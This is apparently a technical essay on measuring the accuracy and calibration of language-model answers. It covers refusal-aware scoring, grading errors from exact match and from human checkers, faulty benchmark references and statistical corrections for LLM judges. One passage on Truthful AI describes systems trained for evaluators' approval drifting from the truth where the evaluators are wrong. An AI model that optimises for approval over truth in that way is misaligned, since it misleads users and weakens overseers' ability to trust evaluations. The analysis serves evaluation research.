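$$\text{Trust-Score} = \frac{F1_{\text{refusal}} + F1_{\text{correctness}} + F1_{\text{citation}}}{3}.$$

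Suppose the documents contain the answers to 60 of 100 questions. A system declines 30 questions, 25 of them correctly, and answers the other 70, of which 55 have an answer in the documents. Its F1 for declining is 2 × 25/(30 + 40) ≈ 0.71, and its F1 for answering is 2 × 55/(70 + 60) ≈ 0.85. The refusal score is the average of the two, 0.78.

For correctness, suppose the 55 answers contain on average 80% of the expected claims that the documents support, for a total of 55 × 0.8 = 44. Precision divides this total by the 70 questions answered, and recall divides it by the 60 questions that have an answer in the documents, so the F1 is 2 × 44/(70 + 60) ≈ 0.68. The citation score measures whether the cited passages support the statements. If it is 0.85, Trust-Score is 0.77.

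This metric treats a correct answer from the model's memory as a failure if the documents don't contain it. That makes sense for a law firm that needs a source for every statement, but less sense for someone who only wants the answer. The equal weights are also arbitrary. If the citation score fell by 0.15 and the correctness score rose by 0.15, the total would stay the same, even though the system would give better answers with worse evidence.

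### Equal totals, different failures

Two systems can have the same net score for opposite reasons. Suppose F and G each get 1,000 questions.

| | System F | System G |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 320 |
| Wrong | 300 | 20 |
| Declined | 100 | 660 |
| Net points if an error costs 0 | 600 | 320 |
| Net points if an error costs 1 | 300 | 300 |
| Net points if an error costs 3 | −300 | 260 |

F and G both have an AA-Omniscience Index of 30. A third of F's answers are wrong, compared with 6% of G's. F is more useful to a writer who is collecting ideas and will check each one anyway, and G is more useful to a pharmacist who can look up the answers when G declines to give one.

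A milder case occurred on the original AA-Omniscience leaderboard, where Claude Fable 5.1 and one setting of GPT-6 Astra both scored 43. Claude had the highest accuracy, 67%, so it was wrong on about 24% of the questions. GPT-6 Astra was not among the top three for accuracy, so it was right on at most 65% of the questions and wrong on at most about 22%. It gave fewer right answers than Claude but also refused more often and made fewer errors, and the index rates the two results as equally good.

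The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists separate rates for accuracy, wrong answers and abstentions on AA-Omniscience, because a single index can hide whether a model makes confident errors or is safe but unhelpful. Ravikumar likewise recommends that benchmarks record correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions separately. Readers can then use these counts to calculate the net score with whatever penalty fits their use. To tell whether G's 20 errors are more dangerous than F's 300, they would also need verdicts on the errors' severity.

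## What human verification measures, and how well

Calibration error, the Brier score and the net scores that penalise wrong answers all take the verdicts as given. But a verdict of "correct" can mean four different things:

- The answer matches a reference answer.
- A person accepts the answer after reading it.
- A person looks up or works out the facts and finds that the answer is right, which is human verification.
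- The answer is true.

An answer that matches a reference answer, or that a person accepts or verifies, is usually true, but not always. One collection of trivia questions gives Cleveland as the largest city in Ohio. Columbus is now larger, so the true answer doesn't match the collection's. People also accept false answers. In Jones and colleagues' study, they did so 48% of the time when an always-wrong assistant argued for those answers without any feedback. And someone who checks an old atlas may verify "Cleveland" and still be wrong.

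### Credibility and truth

*Truthful AI* (2021) proposes standards that would require AI systems to avoid stating falsehoods, with institutions that test systems before release and rule on complaints afterwards. One critic objects that such standards can measure only *credibility*, meaning how rarely a system says anything its evaluators recognise as badly wrong, and not whether it makes only true statements. The best way for a developer to pass the test is to train the system for the evaluators' approval, which leads it away from the truth wherever the evaluators are mistaken. If 95% of people believe something false and hate the thought that it might be false, a system that correctly denies it will probably fail. If the evaluators also demand consistency, a system has to accept other falsehoods that fit the first one in order to pass.

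The proposal already partly answers this criticism. Because people often don't know what is false, it targets statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. It also allows for mistakes by evaluators, who should hear evidence from the developer, publish their reasoning in at least some cases, and treat many judgments as provisional. A system could even contradict the consensus if it added caveats, for example by saying that the Earth seems flat to it but that almost every scientist disagrees. The critic replies that caveats can also mislead. If a system that knows a lot about a subject claims to have no idea whether the consensus is right, users may conclude that the consensus is doubtful.

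The objection is correct about measurement, since a test can record only what its evaluators conclude. But researchers can study the gap between credibility and truth by asking how often evaluators are wrong and whether they find out. The gap is negligible for a question about the capital of Australia. The objection is strongest when nearly every potential evaluator shares the same error, because repeating the verification won't reveal it.

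### When reference answers select the wrong confidence scores

Matching answers to a reference is much cheaper than human verification but can be less accurate, as a study of short factual questions shows. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a compressed Qwen3-8B, answer questions from three public data sets and state how likely each answer was to be right. A program then labelled the answers by *exact match*, which accepts an answer only if its wording matches a reference answer.

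The researchers used these labels as a developer might, fitting Platt and isotonic maps on 107 questions to recalibrate the scores. They used another 48 questions to pick the rule with the lowest Brier score for each combination of model and data set. That rule was a recalibrated score in four of the six combinations and a constant in the other two. The researchers fixed these choices before people checked the 180 answers to the remaining 90 questions. The checkers judged 115 answers right and 26 wrong, and nearly all the others were refusals.

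On these 141 answers, exact-match labels made the chosen rules look better than the models' raw confidence by 0.239 on the Brier score. When humans judged the same answers, the rules were worse by 0.103, scoring 0.220 against 0.117. Giving every answer a confidence of 82%, the true accuracy, would have scored 0.150, so the rules did worse than a constant that carries no information about individual answers.

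Exact match accepted none of the 26 wrong answers, but it rejected 48 of the 115 right ones (42%). Some of these were worded differently from the reference, and in other cases the reference list was incomplete or partly wrong. The recalibrated scores therefore tracked the chance of matching the reference, which was much lower than the chance of being right. If a system had released only answers scoring at least 0.8, the chosen rules would have withheld 57.4 more right answers per 100 than raw confidence would have, but only 7.8 more wrong ones.

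An exact formula describes how grading errors affect such a comparison. Suppose rules $a$ and $b$ give answer $i$ the scores $p_{ai}$ and $p_{bi}$. Let $Y_i$ be the human verdict and $s_i$ the grade from some other source, such as exact match. Write $\Delta$ for the Brier score of $a$ minus that of $b$, so that a negative value favours $a$. For $n$ answers,

$$\Delta_s - \Delta_Y = -\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_{ai}-p_{bi})(s_i - Y_i).$$

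The proof takes one line. For any grade $s$,

$$(p_a - s)^2 - (p_b - s)^2 = p_a^2 - p_b^2 - 2s\,(p_a - p_b),$$

and the terms without $s$ cancel when we subtract the same expression with $Y$ in place of $s$.

For one correct answer in the study, raw confidence was 1.00 and the isotonic score was 0.72. Exact match wrongly marked the answer incorrect, which gives penalties of 1 for raw confidence and 0.52 for the isotonic score. The human verdict of "correct" gives penalties of 0 and 0.08. The exact-match error therefore shifted the comparison by 0.56 in favour of the isotonic score, twice the 0.28 gap between the two scores.

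A grading error has no effect on the comparison between two rules if both give the answer the same score. Errors in one direction add up if the same rule is always less confident about the misgraded answers. A grader that makes many errors in both directions can therefore distort the comparison less than one that makes fewer errors, all of them rejections of right answers. A grader's average error rate doesn't show which kind it is.

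Feng and colleagues repeated the procedure on 255 new questions, this time choosing a single rule for all cases. The table gives the Brier score of the chosen rules minus that of raw confidence, so a positive number means the chosen rule did worse than raw confidence.

| | First test, 141 answers | New questions, 144 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match labels | −0.239 | −0.121 |
| Human verdicts | +0.103 | +0.017 |
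| 95% interval for human verdicts | 0.033 to 0.166 | −0.031 to 0.060 |
| Human verdicts, with refusals counted as failures | +0.134 | +0.051 |

The reversal goes in the same direction on the new questions, but it is small enough to be chance unless refusals count as failures. There is good evidence that exact match can mark right answers wrong. It is still unclear how often this leads a developer to choose a clearly worse rule.

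### Grading with facts as well as references

To avoid one-sided errors, Feng and colleagues built FactForm, an automatic judge that accepts a match with a reference and otherwise looks for independent evidence. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches and then a short factual note from the results. It sees only the question at this stage, so the answer can't influence which evidence it finds. The judge then fills in a fixed form, and a program converts the entries into a score:

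| What the judge enters | Score |
|---|---|
| No real answer | 0 |
| Several candidate answers | 0.25 |
| A match with a reference | 1 |
| No match, and the note supports the answer | 1 |
| No match, and the note contradicts the answer | 0 |
| Less precise than the reference, and the note doesn't settle it | 0.85 |
| Only some of the requested items, and the note doesn't settle it | 0.6 |
| A different answer, the note doesn't settle it, and the judge believes it is correct / is unsure / believes it is incorrect | 0.75 / 0.5 / 0 |

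A false statement about what the question asks multiplies the score by 0.25. The final score is 90% this result and 10% the judge's estimate of how likely a careful fact-checker is to accept the answer. "Columbus" scores 1 because the note supports it.

Feng and colleagues tested FactForm on 998 answers from EVOUNA, a collection of older systems' answers to trivia questions. Its balanced error, the average of its error rates on right and wrong answers, was 0.077. The best of eight other graders was a language model that saw only the references, with a balanced error of 0.112. FactForm's AUROC was 0.985, and no other grader exceeded 0.930.

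FactForm's advantage came from answers labeled wrong in EVOUNA, about 30% of which the human checkers found to be right. Among answers labeled right, the judge with only the references was more accurate. When GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek as the judge model, FactForm still ranked answers better but no longer had the lower balanced error. Looking up facts can also introduce mistakes. A gale is force 8 on the Beaufort scale, but a loosely worded note led FactForm to give the answer "9" a score of 0.98.

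Whether better grading leads to better confidence scores remains unclear. FactForm picked the best rule in the two earlier tests, but Feng and colleagues had used the answers from those tests to develop it. On the EVOUNA answers, FactForm and most of the other graders narrowly missed the best rule.

### What agreement between checkers shows

The comparison with FactForm depends on human verdicts for 400 of the 998 answers. Feng and colleagues selected all 167 answers on which FactForm and the other language-model judges disagreed, plus 233 chosen at random from the rest, and weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Two people labelled each answer independently. They saw only the question and the answer, looked up the facts themselves and recorded a source, and were instructed not to use language models. They disagreed on 44 answers, which a third person settled after reading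 both explanations but none of the automatic scores.

The two checkers agreed on 89% of the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance agreement. If $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected if each checker gave the same mix of verdicts at random, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Suppose two checkers judge 100 answers:

| | B says right | B says wrong |
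|---|---|---|
| A says right | 84 | 6 |
| A says wrong | 6 | 4 |

Two people check 100 answers and agree on 88, so their observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.88. Each calls 90% of the answers right, so chance alone would produce agreement of $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, and kappa is 0.06/0.18 ≈ 0.33. If each had called half the answers right and they had still agreed on 88, kappa would be 0.38/0.50 = 0.76. Kappa therefore depends on how common wrong answers are and on how carefully people check, so comparing values from different tests is risky.

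The two human checkers' agreement on Feng and colleagues' 400 answers, measured by kappa, was 0.74. Kappa was 0.85 for the randomly chosen answers but only 0.50 for those on which the automatic judges disagreed, so human verdicts were least consistent where the researchers needed them most. The ranking of the graders doesn't depend on how disputes between the checkers were settled. FactForm kept its lead when the researchers used either checker's verdicts throughout or dropped the disputed answers.

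Two people who consult the same outdated page will agree on the same wrong verdict, so agreement doesn't establish accuracy. Estimating error rates from agreement requires further assumptions. If two checkers give yes-or-no verdicts and each errs independently with probability $e$, they disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$. Disagreement on 11% of answers would then mean that each is wrong about 6% of the time. Errors caused by something they share, such as a bad source, add to that rate and don't show up in kappa. The third person can't correct these errors either, because that person sees only the disagreements.

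### The ceiling set by wrong verdicts

Even a small error rate among verdicts limits what a test can show about a very good system. If a share $\varepsilon$ of verdicts is flipped at random, answers with a true chance $a$ of being right appear right with probability

$$a' = a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\,\varepsilon.$$

If a system is right 99% of the time ($a = 0.99$) and human verifiers misjudge 5% of answers ($\varepsilon = 0.05$), the system would appear to be right 0.9405 + 0.0005 = 94.1% of the time. Even a perfect system would appear to be right only 95% of the time. A system that correctly reports 99% confidence would therefore look overconfident by almost five percentage points, and a developer who recalibrated its scores to match these verdicts would make them worse.

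Most of the answers marked wrong would also be right. Of 1,000 answers from the 99% system, about 59 would be marked wrong, and about 50 of those would be right. Someone who wants to learn from the system's mistakes should therefore recheck those answers first.

Adding checkers can make human verification more accurate. If three people each err independently on 5% of answers, their majority verdict is wrong only 0.7% of the time. But if they all rely on the same faulty source, a majority vote won't correct the errors it causes.

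Grading errors are seldom random in practice. In Feng and colleagues' first test, exact match rejected 42% of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones. If it rejected the same share of a perfect system's answers, that system would look 58% accurate. Errors can also be concentrated in one subject or favour models that phrase their answers like the reference answers.

### When the checkers or the reference answers are wrong

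Comparisons between human and automatic judges depend on what each had to establish. Wei and colleagues compared SAFE, their search-based judge, with the freelancers' labels that Min and colleagues had collected for FActScore. The two agreed on 72% of about 16,000 claims. Wei and colleagues then checked 100 of the disagreements themselves and sided with SAFE in 76.

The comparison between SAFE and the freelancers is weaker evidence against human checkers than it seems. The freelancers could use only Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web, so a freelancer could follow the instructions and still be overruled. The 100 cases also can't reveal errors that SAFE and the freelancers shared. The comparison still shows that paying a person to label claims doesn't guarantee verdicts good enough to serve as the standard for an automatic judge.

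Reference answers by experts can be wrong too. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 very difficult questions from specialists in dozens of subjects for *Humanity's Last Exam*. They accepted a question only if the leading models of the time failed it, though one model could get a multiple-choice question right by luck. This rule makes the test hard, but it also favours questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong.

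A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong reference answer and models always "fail" those, while they fail 20% of the sound questions. The share of faulty questions among those that survive is then

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2} \approx 21\%.$$

The human review could not be expected to remove all of these, because reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if doing so would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues later had experts audit samples of 300 questions, let the original authors respond, and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public reference answers. For biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Phan and colleagues argue that some of the dissenters were mistaken, because in several cases only one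 reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. The share of wrong answers could therefore be lower than these rates of disagreement.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole test. Outside experts judged each question and reference answer, several models tried to solve each question eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. They found 668 questions sound, repaired 1,143 and left 689 undecided. In some of the repaired questions, only the explanation was faulty, which doesn't affect a model's score, so not all 1,143 had wrong reference answers.

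In one repaired computing question, one model drafts text and a second model decides how much of the draft to accept. The question asked what share the second model accepts on average if the two are the same model. The reference answer was "less than 1", because of tiny numerical differences between computer chip operations. In theory the share is exactly 1, so a model that answered the question with correct reasoning had been marked wrong.

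The next table covers only questions where the repair changed the problem or the answer. Calibration error is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% | 63 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 50.2% | 59 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% | 74 | 45 |

Much of the apparent overconfidence on these questions was confidence in answers that the repaired test accepts. Correcting the faulty references raised accuracy over the whole test by 8 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model, but did not change the order of the seven models in the published results. On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

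The size of the improvement may be overstated. Models helped to identify faulty questions and sometimes to propose repairs, although experts decided which repairs to adopt. If the experts favoured the models' answers, the repaired test would be too generous to similar models. The research team belongs to Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested. A second audit by people who had not seen any model's answers would provide stronger evidence.

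### Disagreement among experts as information

Some of the 689 undecided questions remained so because experts disagreed or because the answer depended on unstated assumptions. A single reference answer would hide this. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) makes the same point about bone marrow samples, which expert readers sometimes interpret differently enough to change the diagnosis. Labels set by majority vote hide that disagreement, so a model that matches 94% of them doesn't necessarily match clinical reality 94% of the time.

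One alternative is a *soft label*, which records how the verdicts are distributed. Suppose three of five specialists think that a growth is malignant and two think it is benign. One system reports a 60% chance of malignancy and another reports 100%. If the majority vote counts as the truth, the Brier penalties are 0.16 for the first system and 0 for the second. Averaged over all five verdicts, the penalties are 0.24 and 0.40. The first system, whose estimate matches the split among the specialists, gets the lower penalty only when all five verdicts are counted.

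However, if 60% of experts diagnose cancer, that doesn't mean there is a 60% chance of cancer. All five may have missed something that a tissue test would reveal, and five people are a small sample of expert opinion. Stutz and colleagues deal with some of this uncertainty in *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth* (2025). From several dermatologists' ranked lists of possible diagnoses, they estimate a range of plausible probabilities for each condition. They then draw many sets of probabilities from that range, score the AI system against each set, and report the average and spread of the scores. They found that scoring against a single label overestimated how well systems recognised skin conditions.

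Checkers can also disagree because some are stricter than others. One of Feng and colleagues' two checkers called 113 answers incorrect, and the other called 88 incorrect. *STABLEVAL* (2026) presents a method that estimates how strict and how reliable each checker is, and how ambiguous each item is, instead of reducing the judgments to one hard label. These estimates can show whether a checker needs better instructions or a question needs rewriting. But they rely on patterns of agreement, so they can't reveal a mistake that all the checkers make.

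Averaging scores does not help when experts have different aims. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that experts who assessed the safety of mental-health chatbots disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies. Suppose one therapist scores a reply 1 because it comforts the user, and another scores it 0 because it fails to challenge a harmful belief. The average of 0.5 reflects neither opinion, and a reply that both consider mediocre would get the same score. Publishing both scores with the reasons would be more useful to a clinic, which could follow the expert whose approach it shares.

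*OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) keeps such disagreements in its results. Two oncologists labelled the same 50 lung-cancer cases from a test of AI advice to tumour boards, the groups of specialists who plan cancer treatment. Neither saw the other's verdicts, the reference labels or the AI systems' answers, and they did not have to agree afterwards. The researchers chose 30 of the cases from those on which AI systems disagreed, so the sample is better for finding where experts differ than for estimating how often they do.

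A graded verdict can also record that a statement is ambiguous. *Truthful AI* suggests that evaluators score each interpretation from 0 to 1 and weight each score by how likely a listener is to understand the statement that way. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest by volume. If 90% of listeners would take it to mean tallest, the statement scores 0.9. That score reflects ambiguity, but other grades may reflect doubt about the facts or disagreement about values, so a published grade needs a note saying which it reflects.

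### Answers beyond the checker's competence

A verdict is valuable to the extent that the checker treats right and wrong answers differently. Suppose a system is right with probability $a$, and a checker approves right answers with probability $r$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. An approved answer is then right with probability

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{a\,r}{a\,r + (1-a)\,f}.$$

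Suppose 80% of answers are right ($a = 0.8$) and a checker approves 95% of the right ones ($r = 0.95$). If the checker approves only 5% of wrong answers, approval raises the chance that an answer is right from 80% to 98.7%. If the wrong answers are so persuasive that the checker approves 60% of them, approval raises the chance only to 86%. If the checker approves 95% of wrong answers too, the chance stays at 80%. Kappa might not reveal this problem, since a persuasive answer may convince two checkers equally.

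*Truthful AI* calls for evaluators who understand every important topic at least as well as the system does. Otherwise they must either penalise claims they can't verify, which deprives users of the system's better understanding, or accept them, which lets the system make any such claim unchecked. In 2021, the paper could still assume that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost all questions. That assumption no longer holds. If a person merely finds an expert-level answer convincing, their verdict measures acceptance, the second of the four senses of "correct".

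Checking an answer can take much less skill than producing it. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and scientists can test a prediction with a laboratory experiment even if none of them could have made it. Similarly, people can test a program by running it, and a computer can check some proofs. The hardest answers to verify are those that nobody can test this way, such as a long argument about the effects of a new law.

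Checkers can also protect themselves against persuasive writing by looking for evidence before they read the answer's explanation. Feng and colleagues' checkers had to find their own sources, and FactForm retrieves its evidence without seeing the answer. *Truthful AI* suggests asking the system follow-up questions, such as whether the user would change their mind after researching the topic for a day. This could expose an omission, but only if the system answers truthfully, and a checker who doesn't know the subject well may be unable to tell whether it has.

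Checking each claim in an answer separately can also miss errors, because an answer can mislead by what it omits, as in Wu and colleagues' medical cases. To catch such an error, the checker has to work out what this user will conclude from the answer and verify that conclusion too.

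## Estimating reliability from a limited number of human checks

Human verification can take several minutes per answer, so a developer with 10,000 answers to grade may only be able to pay for a few hundred checks. An automatic judge can grade all 10,000, but it makes mistakes, and grading more answers doesn't remove a systematic error. The developer can use the human checks to measure the judge's errors and correct its overall result. This improves the estimate of a system's average score, whereas recalibration adjusts the scores of individual answers. The methods below treat human verdicts as correct, so checkers' errors carry over into the results.

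### Correcting yes-or-no verdicts

A judge's *sensitivity* $q_1$ is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its *specificity* $q_0$ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a share $\theta$ of the answers is right, the judge accepts the share

$$p = q_1\,\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.7. A system that is right 50% of the time appears to be right 0.45 + 0.15 = 60% of the time, and one that is right 80% of the time appears to be right 0.72 + 0.06 = 78% of the time. The judge overestimates the weaker system's accuracy by 10 points and underestimates the stronger one's by 2, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 18.

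Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - (1-\hat q_0)}{\hat q_1 - (1-\hat q_0)}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models. The denominator, *Youden's J*, is 0.6 here. If J is 0, the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and no correction can recover the accuracy.

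The developer has to estimate both error rates from human checks of $m_1$ right answers and $m_0$ wrong ones. Lee and colleagues give this confidence interval for a test in which the judge grades $n$ answers:

$$\tilde\theta + d \;\pm\; \frac{z}{\tilde J}\sqrt{\frac{\tilde p(1-\tilde p)}{n+z^2} + (1-\tilde\theta)^2 v_0 + \tilde\theta^2 v_1},$$

$$v_0 = \frac{\tilde q_0(1-\tilde q_0)}{m_0+2}, \qquad v_1 = \frac{\tilde q_1(1-\tilde q_1)}{m_1+2}, \qquad d = 2z^2\big[\tilde\theta v_1 - (1-\tilde\theta)v_0\big].$$

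For 95% confidence, $z$ is 1.96. The tildes mark estimates calculated with a few imaginary results added to the data, which makes the interval more accurate in small samples. The additions are one success and one failure each for sensitivity and specificity, and about two of each for $\hat p$. Any part of the interval outside 0 to 1 is cut off.

Suppose half of 10,000 answers are right, the judge accepts 60% of the 10,000, and checks of 100 right and 100 wrong answers put its sensitivity at 0.9 and its specificity at 0.7. Correcting for the judge's errors gives an interval of 0.41 to 0.59 for the share of right answers. Ignoring those errors gives an interval of 0.59 to 0.61, which misses the true value of 0.5. Nearly all the uncertainty in the corrected estimate comes from the 200 human checks, so having the judge grade another 90,000 answers would barely narrow the interval.

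Lee and colleagues report that about 200 human labels, half of each kind, are enough for an interval shorter than 0.1 when a judge with these error rates accepts 30% of the answers. This case is extreme because the judge would accept 30% even if every answer were wrong, so the estimate is 0 and the lower half of the interval is cut off. Their formula also seems to require more labels than they report. With 100 of each kind, the interval runs from 0 to 0.13, and it becomes shorter than 0.1 only at about 180 of each.

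A developer who can choose how many right and wrong answers to check gets the shortest interval, if the judge is fairly accurate, with roughly

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{\hat p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-\hat q_0}{1-\hat q_1}}.$$

If the judge accepts 90% of answers and errs equally often on right and wrong ones, the ratio of wrong to right answers checked should be 1 to 9, so 200 checks should cover 20 wrong answers and 180 right ones. Because few answers are wrong, a poor estimate of specificity has little effect on the reliability estimate. Lee and colleagues suggest first checking about ten right and ten wrong answers to get rough error rates for the formula.

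The rule is hard to follow because nobody knows which answers are wrong before checking them. Picking answers that the judge rejected would find wrong ones quickly, but would also make the judge look better at rejecting wrong answers than it is. The rule is easiest to follow when people have already labelled a large collection of similar answers.

### Correcting graded verdicts

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, also works for grades. It takes the judge's average grade and adds the average difference between human and judge on the checked answers. If the judge gives answer $i$ the grade $j_i$ and a person gives it $h_i$, the estimate is

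$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} j_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{checked}} (h_i - j_i).$$

Suppose a judge's grades average 0.81 on 10,000 answers. On 200 randomly chosen answers, people's grades are 0.06 lower on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20. The estimate is 0.81 − 0.06 = 0.75. If the judge's grades have a standard deviation of 0.35, the margin of error is

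$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20^2}{200} + \frac{0.35^2}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.03.$$

If human grades also have a standard deviation of 0.35, the 200 human grades alone would give a margin of about 0.05. Matching the combined estimate without the AI grades would take about 580 human grades, nearly three times as many.

The saving depends on the judge giving high grades to the same answers as people do. If its grades had the same spread but no relation to people's, the differences would have a standard deviation of 0.49, and the developer would do better to ignore the judge. A later version, PPI++, avoids this problem by multiplying all the judge's grades by a weight $\lambda$. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, write it as

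$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unchecked}} j_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{checked}} (h_i - \lambda j_i),$$

where $U$ is the number of unchecked answers. With $\lambda = 0$ the estimate is just the average human grade, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is essentially the original method. For any fixed $\lambda$ it is correct on average, however biased the judge is.

With the best $\lambda$ and many unchecked answers, the share of human checks saved is approximately the squared correlation between the judge's grades and people's. In the example, the correlation is about 0.84 and its square is 0.70. Setting $\lambda$ to about 0.82 makes the estimate from 200 checks as precise as one from about 3.2 times as many checks without the judge, a slightly larger gain than with $\lambda = 1$. A judge that reliably gave better answers lower grades would be just as useful, because $\lambda$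 can be negative.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six collections of machine translations with human scores. They repeatedly drew samples of 20 to 200 inputs with human scores and 800 without, and estimated how much better one translation system was than another. With GEMBA, a judge based on a language model, 95% intervals from the automatic scores alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone.

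The researchers also found that comparing two systems on the same inputs is more efficient. Using different inputs for each system raised the variance of the prediction-powered estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the collection.

Small samples need more care because the developer estimates both $\lambda$ and the margin of error from the same few checks. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the standard test too often found differences that did not exist when samples were small, and a test based on random reshuffling was more reliable. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, sets a minimum of 15 human labels. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a judge worth using if its squared correlation with people is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2.

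### When the checked answers differ from the rest

Developers sometimes reuse old human checks for new answers. Rogan–Gladen then assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same, while prediction-powered inference assumes that the average difference between human and judge scores has stayed the same.

In another example with the same judge (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7), 80% of the checked answers were right, but only 50% of the new ones are.

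| | Checked answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Accepted by the judge | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Prediction-powered estimate | – | 0.62 |
| Rogan–Gladen estimate | – | 0.50 |

Prediction-powered inference adds the old difference of 0.02 and gives the wrong result, while Rogan–Gladen gives the right one. But if the new answers are also more persuasive, so that the judge's specificity drops to 0.5, the judge accepts 70% of them. Prediction-powered inference then gives an estimate of 0.72 and Rogan–Gladen gives 0.67, both far too high. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another estimator based on the judge's error rates, including a version that lets those rates differ between groups of answers.

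It is safest to draw the checked answers at random from the ones the developer wants to grade. Both methods' assumptions then hold, apart from chance differences between the checked answers and the rest, and prediction-powered inference is usually more precise than Rogan–Gladen. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and people check 200 random answers. Even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers, the margin of error is 0.052 with Rogan–Gladen, compared with 0.042 with the human verdicts alone and 0.032 with PPI++.

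Rogan–Gladen does worse here than ignoring the judge because it uses the human verdicts only to estimate the judge's error rates. It discards their direct evidence of the system's accuracy, which is also why it still works when that accuracy changes. A result by Lee and colleagues implies that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before Rogan–Gladen can beat human checks alone. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' responses, was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

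### Sharing one correction between models

If a judge's error rates really were the same for every model, a developer could measure them once and use them for all later models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, a study from May 2026, shows how badly this can go wrong. With a shared correction, the estimated difference between models A and B is

$$\hat\theta_A - \hat\theta_B = \frac{\hat p_A - \hat p_B}{\hat J}.$$

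Dividing by a small J magnifies any difference in how the judge treats the two models. In the study, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Judges read the models' reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether it led to the right answer. Fiedler knew the right answers and could compare each estimate with the truth. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge.

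| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.003 | +0.048 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared correction | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate corrections | −0.037 (−0.176 to +0.081) | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) |
| PPI++, separate corrections | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) |

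In biology, the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The shared correction was estimated from Qwen's answers, so it treated the judge's extra rejections of Gemma's right answers as errors by Gemma. It then multiplied the gap between the two models by about 2.6. The corrected scores therefore indicated, with high confidence, that Gemma was much worse than Qwen, although Gemma was the better model.

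Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections used twice as many labels and avoided the confident mistake, but the biology interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ used the same number of labels as the shared correction and got the direction right in biology, but its interval did not contain the true difference. These results come from one random split of the questions into checked and unchecked, so they show how the methods can fail but not how often.

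Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. In biology, a developer could have seen the problem in advance from these figures. But in maths the interval for the difference included zero, and the shared correction still gave a confident wrong answer. Measuring J for each model also requires human labels for each one, which removes much of the saving from sharing a correction. Switching to PPI++ while still sharing the correction doesn't help, because Fiedler proves that the estimate is then identical to Rogan–Gladen's.

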